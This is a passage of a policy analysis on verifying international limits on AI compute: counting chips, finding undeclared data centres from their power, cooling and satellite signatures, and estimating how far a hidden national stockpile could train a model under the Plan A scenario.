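Plan A's estimate fits the middle row, where the devices achieve a tenth of a data centre's utilisation. That seems high for phones and ordinary laptops, because they depend on slow connections and their owners use them, switch them off and let the batteries run down. The true share is therefore probably higher than 10%, which strengthens Alexander's conclusion about secrecy.

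It may not stay safe. At current growth rates, he writes, the total computing power of consumer devices will double by the mid-2030s, and an economic boom driven by AI could bring that forward. Plan A would respond by capping production or redesigning consumer chips so that they can't train AI. Better algorithms could make consumer devices a risk sooner. If the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year, as in the estimate cited earlier, a training run that needs 7% of the world's devices today would need less than 1% in two years. One reader of AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan objected that somebody may eventually publish an algorithm that works on modest hardware, after which limits on large clusters would achieve little. Plan A tries to slow research on algorithms partly for this reason.

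### Gaming cards

The larger weakness in Plan A's estimate is that it averages over all devices. A government training a model on consumer hardware would ignore phones and buy the fastest gaming cards, then put them in a building with proper network equipment.

IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, written before GPT-5 came out, considers this feasible. It estimates that data-centre GPUs would train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025 and about five times as fast in 2035. Gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much. They are awkward to fit into data centres, and Nvidia's software licence forbids using many of them there, but IAPS thinks a substantial engineering effort could overcome such problems. Workshops in China already refit gaming cards with more memory.

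If a gaming card trains at a third of an H100's speed, about 310,000 of them could complete the same run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. At $3,000 each, they would cost less than $1 billion. IAPS thinks Chinese buyers could probably acquire millions of cards this decade under the export policy at the time, though better enforcement could cut the number by about two-thirds.

The factor of three may be too favourable for the largest models, which need more memory and communication than those IAPS had in mind. If gaming cards were ten times slower than an H100, the run would need about a million of them. That is still tiny compared with the 520 million average devices in the table, and a government could probably keep a million cards in warehouses without the public noticing.

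IAPS is less worried about China using gaming cards to catch up. It expects a stockpile of them to provide at most about a fifth as much computing power as China's own AI chips, and sees little reason to build one if domestic chips are plentiful. But a covert project might want gaming cards because a count would leave them out. Each card is equivalent to a third of an H100e, so every million cards would add 330,000 H100e to the possible hidden stock.

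### Which chips to count

A count of AI chips needs a written rule for which processors to include. The obvious criteria are speed, memory, the links between chips, and whether the maker sells the chip for data centres.

| Rule | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| At least half an H100's speed | A100, H20, Ascend 910B, Cambricon's Siyuan 590, slower gaming cards |
| Uses HBM | Ascend 950PR, gaming cards |
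| Fast links to other chips | L40, gaming cards, AI chips with deliberately slower links |
| Sold for data centres | Gaming cards, and anything the seller describes as something else |

The speed rule would leave out the A100s from Nvidia's 2023 fiscal year, the H20s from 2024, and two years' production of 910Bs and Siyuan 590s. Together these add up to nearly 700,000 H100e, about as much as the median estimate of smuggling. Designers could also adjust their chips to avoid the rule. The Ascend 950 has just over half an H100's speed, so Huawei could take it off the list by slowing it by 2%.

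A rule that counts only chips with HBM would leave out about 380,000 H100e of Huawei's production in 2026. Counting any chip with at least 64 gigabytes of memory would include the 950PR, but it could miss gaming cards that workshops upgrade with more memory after they leave the factory.

Link speed has already failed as a dividing line. In 2022 the United States restricted chips partly by link speed, so Nvidia made slower-linked versions of the A100 and H100 for China, called the A800 and H800. These made up about 20% of Nvidia's sales until a new rule banned them a year later, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. Link speed is also a poor measure of how well a whole system works. Huawei's CloudMatrix system connects 384 weak chips across 16 racks, so each chip can exchange data quickly with far more chips than a chip in Nvidia's 72-chip rack can.

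US export rules exempt gaming cards because they aren't designed or marketed for data centres. IAPS recommended keeping that distinction for now, because it is very hard to write a technical definition that chip designers can't get around.

A safer rule would count any chip that meets at least one of the four tests. That would cover some gaming cards, but MIRI's threshold of 16 H100e would avoid the need to inspect ordinary gamers' homes. Each card counts as a third of an H100e, so owners would have to register only if they had about 48 in one place. A project with 310,000 cards could stay under the threshold only by splitting them among nearly 6,500 sites, which the draft treaty would forbid it to link.

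## Searching for undeclared data centres

AI chips need electricity, cooling and staff whether or not anyone has recorded them, so inspectors can search for hidden chips by looking for the buildings that house them. If they find an undeclared site with 100,000 H100e, the upper limit on how many could still be hidden drops by 100,000.

A search that finds nothing can also lower the limit, provided it would probably have found hidden sites if they existed. Suppose 1.4 million H100e are missing, and a search has a 50% chance of finding any one site that holds 100,000. If five such sites existed, the search would miss all of them only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). A verifier who accepts that risk may assume there are at most four, together holding 400,000 H100e. The other million could still exist, but only in smaller sites, so a search is more useful if it can find smaller sites.

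### Electricity

In March 2025 the leading AI supercomputer was xAI's Colossus in Memphis. Pilz and colleagues estimate that its 200,000 chips needed about 300 MW, or 1.5 kW per chip. At that rate, 500,000 H100s would need 750 MW. A cluster of 8,000 H100s, which could reach 10^26 FLOP in a year, would need 12 MW.

A load of 750 MW is hard to overlook, since even the largest cryptocurrency mines in a US government survey had a capacity of 500 MW. A load of 12 MW is much less unusual. A 2023 estimate, which Scher and Thiergart cite, put the number of data centres above 10 MW at about 500 worldwide, with a 70% range of 335 to 1,325. These figures are probably too low, because they miss some corporate data centres and many in China.

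Data centres use nearly the same amount of power day and night, which distinguishes them from most commercial buildings in a utility's records. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and chip factories do the same. So do cryptocurrency mines, of which the US government survey found 137, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. The average mine on that list has enough power for 50,000 H100s. Below 10 MW, data centres quickly become harder to identify from their power use. A site with 1,000 H100e uses about as much electricity as a large hospital, and one with 100 can't be distinguished from millions of ordinary business customers.

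Newer chips weaken the signal further because they do more computing per watt. Pilz and colleagues found that the efficiency of leading AI supercomputers improved 1.34-fold a year, while Scher and Thiergart use 1.6-fold a year for chips. The table shows the effect of three years of either trend.

| Hidden computing power | With H100s | Three years newer, at 1.34-fold a year | Three years newer, at 1.6-fold a year |
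|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 H100e | 750 MW | 310 MW | 180 MW |
| 8,000 H100e | 12 MW | 5 MW | 3 MW |

One of Google's sites is on course for a similar change. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the site had about 199,000 H100e in September 2026, running on 237 MW of IT power (the power for the computers, excluding cooling). Epoch AI projects 904,000 H100e on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, which would be 4.5 times the computing power for only two-thirds more IT power.

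A covert project benefits from this only if it can get new chips. If an agreement has put all new chip production under inspection, the project has only its old H100s, which will keep drawing 1.5 kilowatts each until they fail.

Utility records also leave out anyone who generates their own electricity. Scher and Thiergart note that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts. They think a state could secretly set up hundreds of megawatts of power for a training run, though it wouldn't be easy. A foreign inspector can see a utility's records only if the utility, and in practice its government, agrees.

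### Cooling equipment

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, and the cooling equipment usually stands outside or on the roof. Koopmanschap and Barten compared this equipment with that of ordinary buildings. They assume about one kilowatt per chip, and using the Colossus figure instead would raise each site's power by half.

| Size of site | Power | Usual cooling | Where else the equipment is common |
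|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 43% of US commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres, but 3% of smaller ones |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of all US commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100e can fit into about 2,000 square metres, and a row of cooling towers beside a building that small is odd enough to investigate. The chillers for a 1,000 H100e site would look normal on a hotel. The smallest site in the table fits inside a 12-metre shipping container.

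Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect sites above 10 MW. Their main evidence is a test of Joshua Clymer's data-centre classifier, which recognised every facility above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below that size. The largest of those four was only 3.2 MW, so the test doesn't show where between 3.2 and 10 MW recognition begins to fail. None of this evidence comes from deliberately hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e cannot be ruled out if they are actively concealed.

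A real search would also produce false alarms. If inspectors ran a classifier over a million large buildings and it wrongly flagged 1% of them, they would have 10,000 extra buildings to check.

Some large sites lack the telltale cooling equipment. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a standard Amazon data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside but can still house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Thirty thousand Trainium2s are equivalent to about 20,000 H100e, twice the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect cooling to reveal a site. Amazon wasn't trying to hide these data centres. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

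### Epoch AI's satellite survey

Epoch AI's mapping of large AI data centres with satellite images shows what a search can achieve without inspectors. The search usually starts with a tip from a company announcement, a news story, social media or another database. For example, the New York Times reported that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, and Epoch's researchers read that some were in Madison County. They searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and found large buildings that they recognised as Amazon's because they looked like those at its site in Indiana. The researchers also found Amazon and Microsoft buildings by chance while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio.

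Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. The researchers then count the cooling units and measure their fans. A statistical model, based on the specifications of hundreds of products, converts the size and number of fans into cooling capacity, and a formula converts that into power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

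The overhead exists because the cooling system also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. The number of chips is the IT power divided by the power each chip needs, including its share of the power used by the server and network.

One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the site lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to 212 MW.

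Few estimates will be that good. Epoch AI warns that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere between half and twice the model's figure. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes an earlier version of Epoch AI's method, which gives fan speed as the reason. The same unit removes more heat when its fans turn faster, and a satellite image doesn't show their speed.

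Epoch AI has seen smaller errors in practice. Where it had another estimate to compare with, the model's figure was between 77% and 118% of that estimate, and further analysis suggests that 80% of estimates are within a factor of 1.4. This is a generous test because Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit the same reference data. Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause larger errors. When the researchers treated air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin as cooling towers, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

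In November 2025 the survey covered "an estimated 15% of AI compute" delivered worldwide, according to Epoch AI's website at the time, as quoted by 404 Media. At least one press report mistakenly gave 15% as the share the survey missed. By 3 December 2026 coverage had reached 46%, with a 90% range from 30% to 79%.

The survey's coverage tripled in about a year, but 54% of the world's AI computing power is still at sites it doesn't include. If the world's stock is about 52 million H100e at the end of 2026, that is 28 million. Coverage could be as low as 30% or as high as 79%, so the missing amount could be from 11 million to 36 million. Epoch AI concentrates on large sites, mostly in the United States, that began operating in 2024 or later, and acknowledges that many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing power. An intelligence agency would search more widely,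 but a chip's absence from a map made with public methods is not evidence that anyone is hiding it.

### What satellite and thermal images can show

A trained imagery analyst who had worked on Epoch AI's survey examined two sites in more detail for the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The first was a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2025 its builder, Khazna, announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August.

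The second was Colossus. The local utility had said that a new substation there would supply 150 MW. The images showed another of about the same size, which suggested a further 150 MW, and the utility later confirmed the figure. Photographs from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines in April 2025, when xAI had permits for 15. Counting the cooling equipment was less precise, giving a range of roughly 200 to 500 MW, while the published capacity was 300 MW. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, an inspector relying on that range alone would have estimated between 133,000 and 333,000 chips.

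In both cases the analyst knew where to look. The study concludes that satellite images are good for following construction at a known site but not well suited to finding unknown ones. Large data halls can look too generic to identify, clouds block the view, and little changes outside once construction ends. The best time to look is therefore during construction, when a cleared field, foundations and a half-built substation are visible for months. Early images sometimes also show how the rows of racks will be laid out. A government can't later remove those images from a foreign archive.

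The study focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may be inside existing buildings without distinctive features. Koopmanschap and Barten's limit of 10 MW is much lower, perhaps because recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than finding one in a whole country. The difference matters for a training limit because a 50 MW site could hold about 33,000 H100s, which could do 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP in a year of 16-bit training, not much less than it took to train Grok 4.

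Thermal images can show whether a building is in use. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a drone flight over a new 50 MW data-centre unit that was due to start in October 2025. Its cooling equipment was all in place on the roof but was cold, so the unit wasn't running yet. SynMax sells this kind of monitoring, so it has an interest in showing that it works. A drone needs permission to fly, or an operator willing to risk flying without it, but a satellite needs neither. HotSat-2, a commercial thermal satellite launched in March 2026, can distinguish details about 3.5 metres across. The Federation of American Scientists' study says this should be enough to show useful features of a data centre, but leaves the testing to future research. Nobody has yet established how small a site the satellite could find. Many factories also give off heat, so heat alone wouldn't identify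 a data centre.

Sensors on the ground can pick up vibration from a data centre's fans and compressors, even if the site is underground. They have to be close to the site, so they can help check a suspected location but are almost useless for searching a whole country.

### Purchases, staff and informants

Building a data centre also creates records, such as orders and permits. Epoch AI estimates that construction costs about $12 billion per gigawatt of IT power, not counting the servers. If about 600 MW of the 750 MW needed for 500,000 H100s goes to the computers, the buildings, land and utility works would cost around $7 billion. The site would need about 25 cooling towers like those in Omaha, which handle about 30 MW each. Orders on that scale would stand out among a supplier's sales. For 8,000 H100s, construction would cost about $120 million, and the site would need less than half the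 capacity of one such tower. Purchase records are unlikely to reveal a site that small unless it needs something few other customers buy, such as network equipment for linking thousands of AI chips.

Permits can be more informative than sales records. In the United States, a data centre with diesel generators normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application may list the number and size of the generators and include blueprints. This evidence is mainly useful against companies, because a government hiding its own data centre can keep the paperwork secret.

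People are the one source of evidence that doesn't depend directly on how much power a data centre uses. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence as three separate layers of verification, and consider the first two relatively simple to set up. How well these layers work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. If each person who knows has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is 87% with 200 such people and 18% with 20.

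That calculation assumes that each person decides independently, which makes the method look more effective than it is. A government would choose people it trusted, and arresting one informant would frighten the others. The government could also tell the builders and technicians that they were working on an ordinary data centre, so few people on site would have anything to report.

Investigators can also identify the people involved first and trace them to the data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that intelligence agencies start with the individuals and organisations most likely to take part in forbidden research, much as they have when looking for secret weapons programmes. It also suggests sting operations, in which an agent poses as a recruiter for a covert project, or as a customer looking for chips, to see who accepts. The paper predicts that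 AI research will be harder to detect than earlier weapons programmes, because its only inputs with a notable physical footprint are data centres and chips, and it needs relatively few of them.

### Whether to track chips or buildings

Scher and Thiergart would put most of the effort into tracking chips, partly because they expect that a state could hide clusters of about 5,000 chips and train a model across many of them. Each cluster would use about as much electricity as 5,500 American homes, and they think its cooling equipment would be fairly easy to disguise.

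They also argue that a search for data centres would be too broad. They cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data centres' electricity went to work other than AI, so most of the buildings inspectors would have to check would contain no AI chips. Some would run classified government networks, and the government might refuse to let inspectors in. Inspectors who did get in would be looking for AI chips anyway, so it may be simpler to track the chips from the start. There are also far fewer chip factories to watch than medium and large data centres.

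The argument about small sites is the strongest of these. The 80% figure is out of date, and AI's share has almost certainly grown. Classified buildings are a problem for either approach, since a government could keep AI chips in them and refuse to let inspectors in to count the chips. But tracking chips is much better for setting an upper limit. Epoch AI's survey misses sites holding something like 28 million H100e in total. Koopmanschap and Barten's rough count from sales and ownership data left about a million chips unaccounted for, though it used an earlier and smaller world total.

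A search for undeclared data centres can reveal chips that the count misses. Chips made in secret never enter the ledger, but 100,000 of them would still need around 150 MW if each used as much power as an H100, and a satellite can photograph the building that houses them. Scher and Thiergart would monitor data-centre construction as well as chips.

### How much a second method adds

Suppose satellite images have a 60% chance of revealing a hidden site, and informants have a 50% chance. If the two are independent, there is a 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% chance that both miss it, and so an 80% chance that at least one reveals it.

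The two methods may well not be independent. Suppose half of the governments that might cheat are careful and half are careless. Satellites find a careful government's site 20% of the time, and informants find it 10% of the time. For a careless government, the figures are 100% and 90%. The averages are still 60% and 50%, but a careful government escapes both methods 72% of the time and a careless one never does. Overall, 64% of sites are detected, so adding informants to satellites raises detection by 4 percentage points, instead of the 20 it would if the methods were independent.

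A data centre disguised as an ordinary building may still use a suspicious amount of electricity, so Koopmanschap and Barten describe power records and satellite images as independent. They are much less independent when the data centre is small. The electricity a site uses becomes heat, so a site too small to stand out in the utility's records probably has unremarkable cooling equipment as well. It also needs fewer workers and smaller orders from suppliers. The same government controls access to permits, utility records and airspace, and can refuse all three at once.

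The chip count and the search for buildings rely on different evidence, so a trick that defeats one may not defeat the other. A false scrapping certificate can remove a server from the count, but the building where it runs still gives off the same heat. Splitting a large site into ten small ones may hide it from satellites, but the chips inside are still unaccounted for.

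## Estimates of a hidden stock and what it could train

Counts and searches limit how many chips a government could be hiding, but they don't show how many a determined government would manage to hide. The most detailed published estimate of that number is for a Chinese effort, and appears in a July 2026 supplement to Plan A, AI Futures Project's scenario for a US–China deal on AI. The group thinks an American effort could probably hide about as many, but has studied it less closely.

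### Reconciling Plan A's figures

The supplement assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, and that China is competent at hiding chips and the United States at carrying out the plan. By the start of the deal, China could then have acquired between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without the United States getting "unambiguous evidence of violation". (A reader quoted this passage in the comments on *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, a follow-up post by the group.) The range is an 80% interval, which leaves a one-in-ten chance that China would get more than 1.4%.

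*Five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, an essay on the LessWrong forum by a member of the team, gives the median as roughly 0.5%. The reader gave it as 1.5 million H100e. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, and 0.5% of that is only 1 million. The two medians may refer to different dates. If the stock grew 2.6-fold a year, it would reach 300 million about five months later, and 0.5% of that is 1.5 million. The group told the reader that the 1.5 million is "before accounting for detection", so the United States might still discover a project that had reached that size.

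Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that 98.5% of chips are traced, which is almost exactly what remains after subtracting 1.4%. If the figure was calculated that way, it describes the pessimistic end of the interval, and the central estimate would be about 99.5%. Rodriguez and Cox write, in their summary of an interview about the plan, that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that owners could declare. But that figure describes the size of the sites, and the other 1% is presumably mostly in small, legitimate ones.

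Alexander also writes as if China would hide 1.5% of its own chips, but the supplement's percentages are shares of the world's chips. China had roughly a tenth of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, counting smuggled chips. If it still has a tenth when the deal starts, hiding 1.4% of the world's chips would mean hiding 14% of its own. If inspectors located 98.5% of the chips in China, they would miss only 0.15% of the world's, which is close to the optimistic end of the interval.

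In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100e, or 0.25% of 200 million, which is at most half the median estimate. If the estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a competent effort would have about a two-in-three chance of getting more than that.

| Figure | What it describes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1.4% | Share of world computing power that a competent Chinese effort could acquire | Model, 80% interval |
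| 0.5%, or 1.5 million H100e | Median of the same estimate | Model |
| 98.5% | Chips that governments could trace | Probably the top of the interval, rounded |
| 500,000 H100e | Hidden chips in one branch of the scenario | The writers' choice |
| 6 times slower | AI progress with a tenth of the computing power | The team's best guess |
| 20% | Chance that a covert project overtakes the deal | One team member's judgement |

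(The last two figures come up again below.)

The model's outputs also depend on judgement, because nobody has data on how well one superpower could hide AI chips from another that was looking for them. The group writes in *Suggestions For Further Work* that many of its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that the group is still very uncertain.

These figures are estimates, not upper limits like those a count produces. If inspectors couldn't account for 1% of 200 million H100e, the upper limit on the hidden stock would be 2 million H100e, even though much of that might be scrap. That limit is twice what Plan A's median percentage implies.

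Plan A's estimate also depends heavily on the assumption that American enforcement is competent. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers had taken 3.3% of the world's stock to China by the end of 2025, more than twice the top of Plan A's interval. Those 660,000 H100e would be only 0.33% of a stock of 200 million. But if smugglers kept taking 5% of new chips until 2029, they would take another 9 million. Even if the Chinese government declared most of those, the rest could outnumber Plan A's whole estimate.

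### Why the project would fall behind

A covert project with 500,000 H100e could do a training run about 13 times the size of Grok 4's in a year. With 200,000 H100e, the optimistic end of the interval, it could still do one five times the size. AI Futures Project nevertheless expects a covert project to progress very slowly, because it would have much less computing power than the legal projects. In the scenario, about 100 million of the 200 million H100e go to AI research and development, 200 times the covert project's 500,000.

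A team with few chips has to run fewer or smaller experiments, and some ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one. Later, AI systems may do most of the research, with each improvement speeding up the next, which forecasters call an intelligence explosion. Those systems would also need chips to run on, so a team with few chips could run fewer of them.

According to *Suggestions For Further Work*, the group's best guess is that a tenfold cut in computing power would make an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8 times. If the same rule applied to each further tenfold cut, a hundredfold cut would make it 36 times slower:

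slowdown = 6^(log₁₀ of the ratio in computing power)

That extension is a guess, but it allows a rough comparison between the covert project and a leading developer. OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the operational supply at the end of 2025, and 10% of the supply in early 2029 would be 20 million H100e. Alexander writes that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion might take "a year or two". The last column of the table shows how long the covert project would need if the leading developer needed one year. The ranges in brackets use the group's 3.5 and 8 in place of 6.

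| Hidden H100e | Share of 200 million | One-year run, compared with Grok 4 | Years the covert project would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 5 times | 36 (12–64) |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 13 times | 18 (7–28) |
| 1 million | 0.5% | 25 times | 10 (5–15) |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 38 times | 7.5 (4–10) |
| 2.8 million | 1.4% | 71 times | 4.6 (3–6) |

The size of the hidden stock matters more here than the slowdown rule. The time varies eightfold across the interval of stock sizes, and by a factor of two to five depending on the rule.

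Alexander reports the group's calculation that a project with 1.5% of the world's computing power would need "somewhere north of a decade". The table gives less than five years for a stock of nearly that size, or about nine if the leading developer would have needed two years. The mismatch shows that the reassuring answer depends on how fast the explosion would have gone with plenty of chips. The group could still be right, because its model includes more factors than this formula.

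Chip failures would slow the project further. If a fifth of the chips failed each year, as assumed earlier, and no new ones were added, the project would never complete more than about six years' worth of work at its original pace. Of the projects in the table, only the one with 2.8 million H100e would finish, and it would take about eight years.

Under the scenario's deal, the two governments keep raising the permitted level of AI until the mid-2030s, then hold it at about the level of the best human experts while AI systems work on safety. The ban on going further ends around 2040. The covert project can catch up once the permitted level stops rising. A project that began in early 2029 would have about eleven years before the ban ends, which is uncomfortably close to "north of a decade".

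### Better algorithms on the same chips

The table also leaves out any help the project might get from better algorithms developed elsewhere. If the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the same chips can do the work of three times as many after one year and nine times as many after two.

The true rate of software improvement is very uncertain. Epoch AI's 2024 study of language models found that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold improvement a year (range 1.8 to 5.3). The models in the study are now several years old, and the large developers don't publish the rates they see internally. AI Futures Project says most of the uncertainty in its slowdown rule comes from not knowing how fast software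 is currently improving.

The price of running AI models is a poor guide to how much computing training requires. Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that this price falls by about 98% a year, or roughly 40-fold. But part of that drop comes from cheaper chips, competition between sellers and smaller models that copy larger ones, so the computing needed for training has probably fallen much less.

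The next table shows how much a hidden stock could compute each year relative to its first year, assuming it loses a fifth of its chips annually.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 2 times | 6 times |
| 3-fold | 6 times | 80 times |
| 5.3-fold | 18 times | 1,400 times |

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, what is left of the 500,000 H100e after five years would match 40 million H100e running the original algorithms. That gain far outweighs the loss from failing chips. It would help the covert project catch up if an agreement held everyone else at a fixed level, but not in an open race, where the leaders would have the better algorithms too.

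The group's answer, under Plan A, is to pause software progress from about 2030 and have the legal projects advance mainly by adding chips. Its reasoning is that "Algorithms diffuse to covert projects, but compute doesn't". *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique of the plan from Forethought, says total computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. A hidden stock that stayed the same size would fall from 0.25% of the world's chips to 0.0025% after the first of these increases.

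This is a good reason to prefer that permitted progress come from chips rather than algorithms. That approach has drawbacks, though, and the group accepts some of them.

If the deal collapses, all those extra chips could be used in an uncontrolled race. Forethought argues that they would make an intelligence explosion much faster than if no deal had existed. Plan A would have the United States put its new data centres in Mongolia and China put its own in Canada, so that each could destroy its chips before the other seized them.

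The extra chips also make monitoring harder. A 100-fold increase would take the total from 200 million H100e to 20 billion. If owners could misuse 0.1% of that without the monitors noticing, they would have 20 million H100e, or 40 times the hidden stock of 500,000. The team member concedes in a footnote to the essay that, as the total grows, verification has to cover a larger percentage of it to rule out a given amount of secret computing.

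It is unclear whether anyone can pause software progress. Plan A would try to do so partly by restricting large experiments, but the group lists how much that would slow progress as an open question. If the restrictions don't work, it says, governments may need to limit the total amount of computing instead. It also says that a version of the plan that relies on limiting computing would be more enforceable than its own. It would like researchers to look for algorithms that work well only at large scale, since these would be of little use to a project with few chips.

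### Leaks and stolen models

By default, Plan A would make most AI research public so that outsiders could check whether it was safe, but anything published would also reach a covert project. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a* compares this policy with two more secretive ones. Under "filtered transparency", selected auditors see everything but may pass on only safety-relevant information that both governments have agreed to release. Under "algorithmic security", the auditors can communicate almost nothing.

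The estimates treat half of AI progress as coming from algorithms and data, and the other half from training with more computing power. The benefits of that training leak only if somebody steals the model's weights:

progress leaked = ½ × share of algorithms and data leaked + ½ × share of weights stolen

| Policy | Algorithms and data leaked | Weights stolen | Progress leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public research | 67% | 10% | 38% |
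| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7% |

(The essay labels its algorithm column "defended", but its totals only add up if the column shows the share that leaks.)

These numbers are judgements. The algorithm column comes from another Plan A supplement, and the rest are the team member's own. If the numbers are right, secrecy could cut leaks by a factor of about five, but it would also keep safety-relevant information from outsiders. The same essay estimates that they would get 90% of that information under public research and none under algorithmic security.

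When research is public, algorithms account for nearly nine-tenths of the leak, so less leaks if the legal projects improve their algorithms more slowly. The authors therefore think so much openness is an acceptable risk. If the pause on software failed, openness would become far more dangerous.

Counting chips would not stop a covert project from using stolen weights to skip the training run. The project would still need chips to run the model, but a few thousand chips can do a lot of useful work with a model that took millions to train. In the scenario, the two governments quickly become confident that they can stop such theft, and they let training resume in January 2030. The group says the governments would otherwise have to keep training paused, and it isn't sure how early anyone could tell whether they could stop theft.

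A hidden project might also train its model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation and doesn't require stealing the stronger model's weights. The group is looking for better ways to limit how much a project could gain from this. More generally, monitored chips might do work that indirectly helps a hidden project, so a verifier can't assume that a chip is useless to a cheater once it has been located.

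### A new kind of AI

Algorithms could also improve in a single jump, and the yearly averages above would not predict its effect. The reader who quoted the supplement illustrated this by comparing chips to human brains. If a brain does about 10^15 FLOP per second, as one H100 does, then 1.5 million H100e have the raw speed of 1.5 million brains. By this argument, a project that found an algorithm as efficient as the brain's would have more than enough hardware for AI far beyond human ability.

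Published estimates of the brain's computing speed are guesses that differ by several orders of magnitude. Even so, the argument is correct that a limit of 500,000 H100e rules out training today's kind of AI above a certain size, but not training a much more efficient kind that nobody has invented.

AI Futures Project replied that this consideration favours Plan A, since the plan holds back algorithms and lets computing grow. If the rules work, that deals with a breakthrough in a legal laboratory. The reader then asked what would stop a secret project from discovering the forbidden algorithms by itself. The group's best available answer is its slowdown rule. Discovery takes experiments, which take chips, and the legal projects have far more chips and people. This answer is reasonable for the many small improvements that make up most progress, but weaker for a single insight, which a few people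 might have with modest hardware. Past data are a poor guide to how often that happens.

A public breakthrough would be worse in one respect, because governments couldn't take it back. It would make every hidden chip more useful for training, including those in stocks that inspectors had judged too small to matter.

### Training across many small sites

The figures above are based on the assumption that the hidden chips are all in one building, but a covert project would probably spread them out. With newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then exchanges compressed summaries of the changes with the other sites. This avoids exchanging updates over long distances at every step.

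Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion weights, was trained in this way using about 20 copies. The copies exchanged updates every 30 steps, compressed to 1/146 of their full size. The model is supposedly about as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. Its developers didn't train the same model in the ordinary way for comparison, so it is unclear how much the method reduces learning.

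These runs are still small. Astral Codex Ten reports that the largest so far reached 0.1% of a leading model's scale. If that model is Grok 4, the run took 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which 40 H100s in one room could do in a year.

The slowdown depends on the speed of the connection between sites. For a model with a trillion weights, a full update at four bytes per weight is 4 terabytes, and compressing it 146-fold leaves 27 gigabytes. Suppose each site computes for five minutes between exchanges. At 10 megabytes per second, roughly the speed of a home connection, sending the update takes 46 minutes, so the run takes about ten times as long as it would if exchanges were instant. Fast cables between the sites would avoid most of that delay, but nobody has yet shown that the method still works with hundreds of copies of a frontier-sized model.

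Memory sets a firmer limit on the smallest sites. Each copy of a trillion-weight model needs about 200 H100s during training. Sixteen H100s, the most an owner could keep unregistered under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, can hold a model of about 80 billion weights, roughly the size of Covenant-72B. Owners could split a larger model across several sites, but those sites would have to exchange data constantly, which would eliminate the savings from infrequent updates.

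The draft forbids owners from linking such small sets together. It relies on chip tracking, intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections to catch anyone who does, as it does for any other undeclared site, so inspectors wouldn't have to spot every building in a network.

Splitting a hidden stock across many sites gives inspectors many chances to find one. A stock of 500,000 H100s would fill 31,250 sites if each held 16 chips. If each site had only a 0.1% chance of being discovered in a year, inspectors could expect to find about 31 of them. The same chips would be much easier to run at 100 sites of 5,000, but if each site had a 1% chance of discovery, inspectors would have a 63% chance of finding at least one a year. Finding one site wouldn't immediately expose the others, but its chips would have identifiers that lead back to a supplier, and the site would need connections to the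 rest of the network.

If a company spread chips across 31,250 addresses, police would soon investigate some of them. A government could prevent this because it controls the police, so the draft's threshold is much better at stopping private networks than states.

### The risk over a decade

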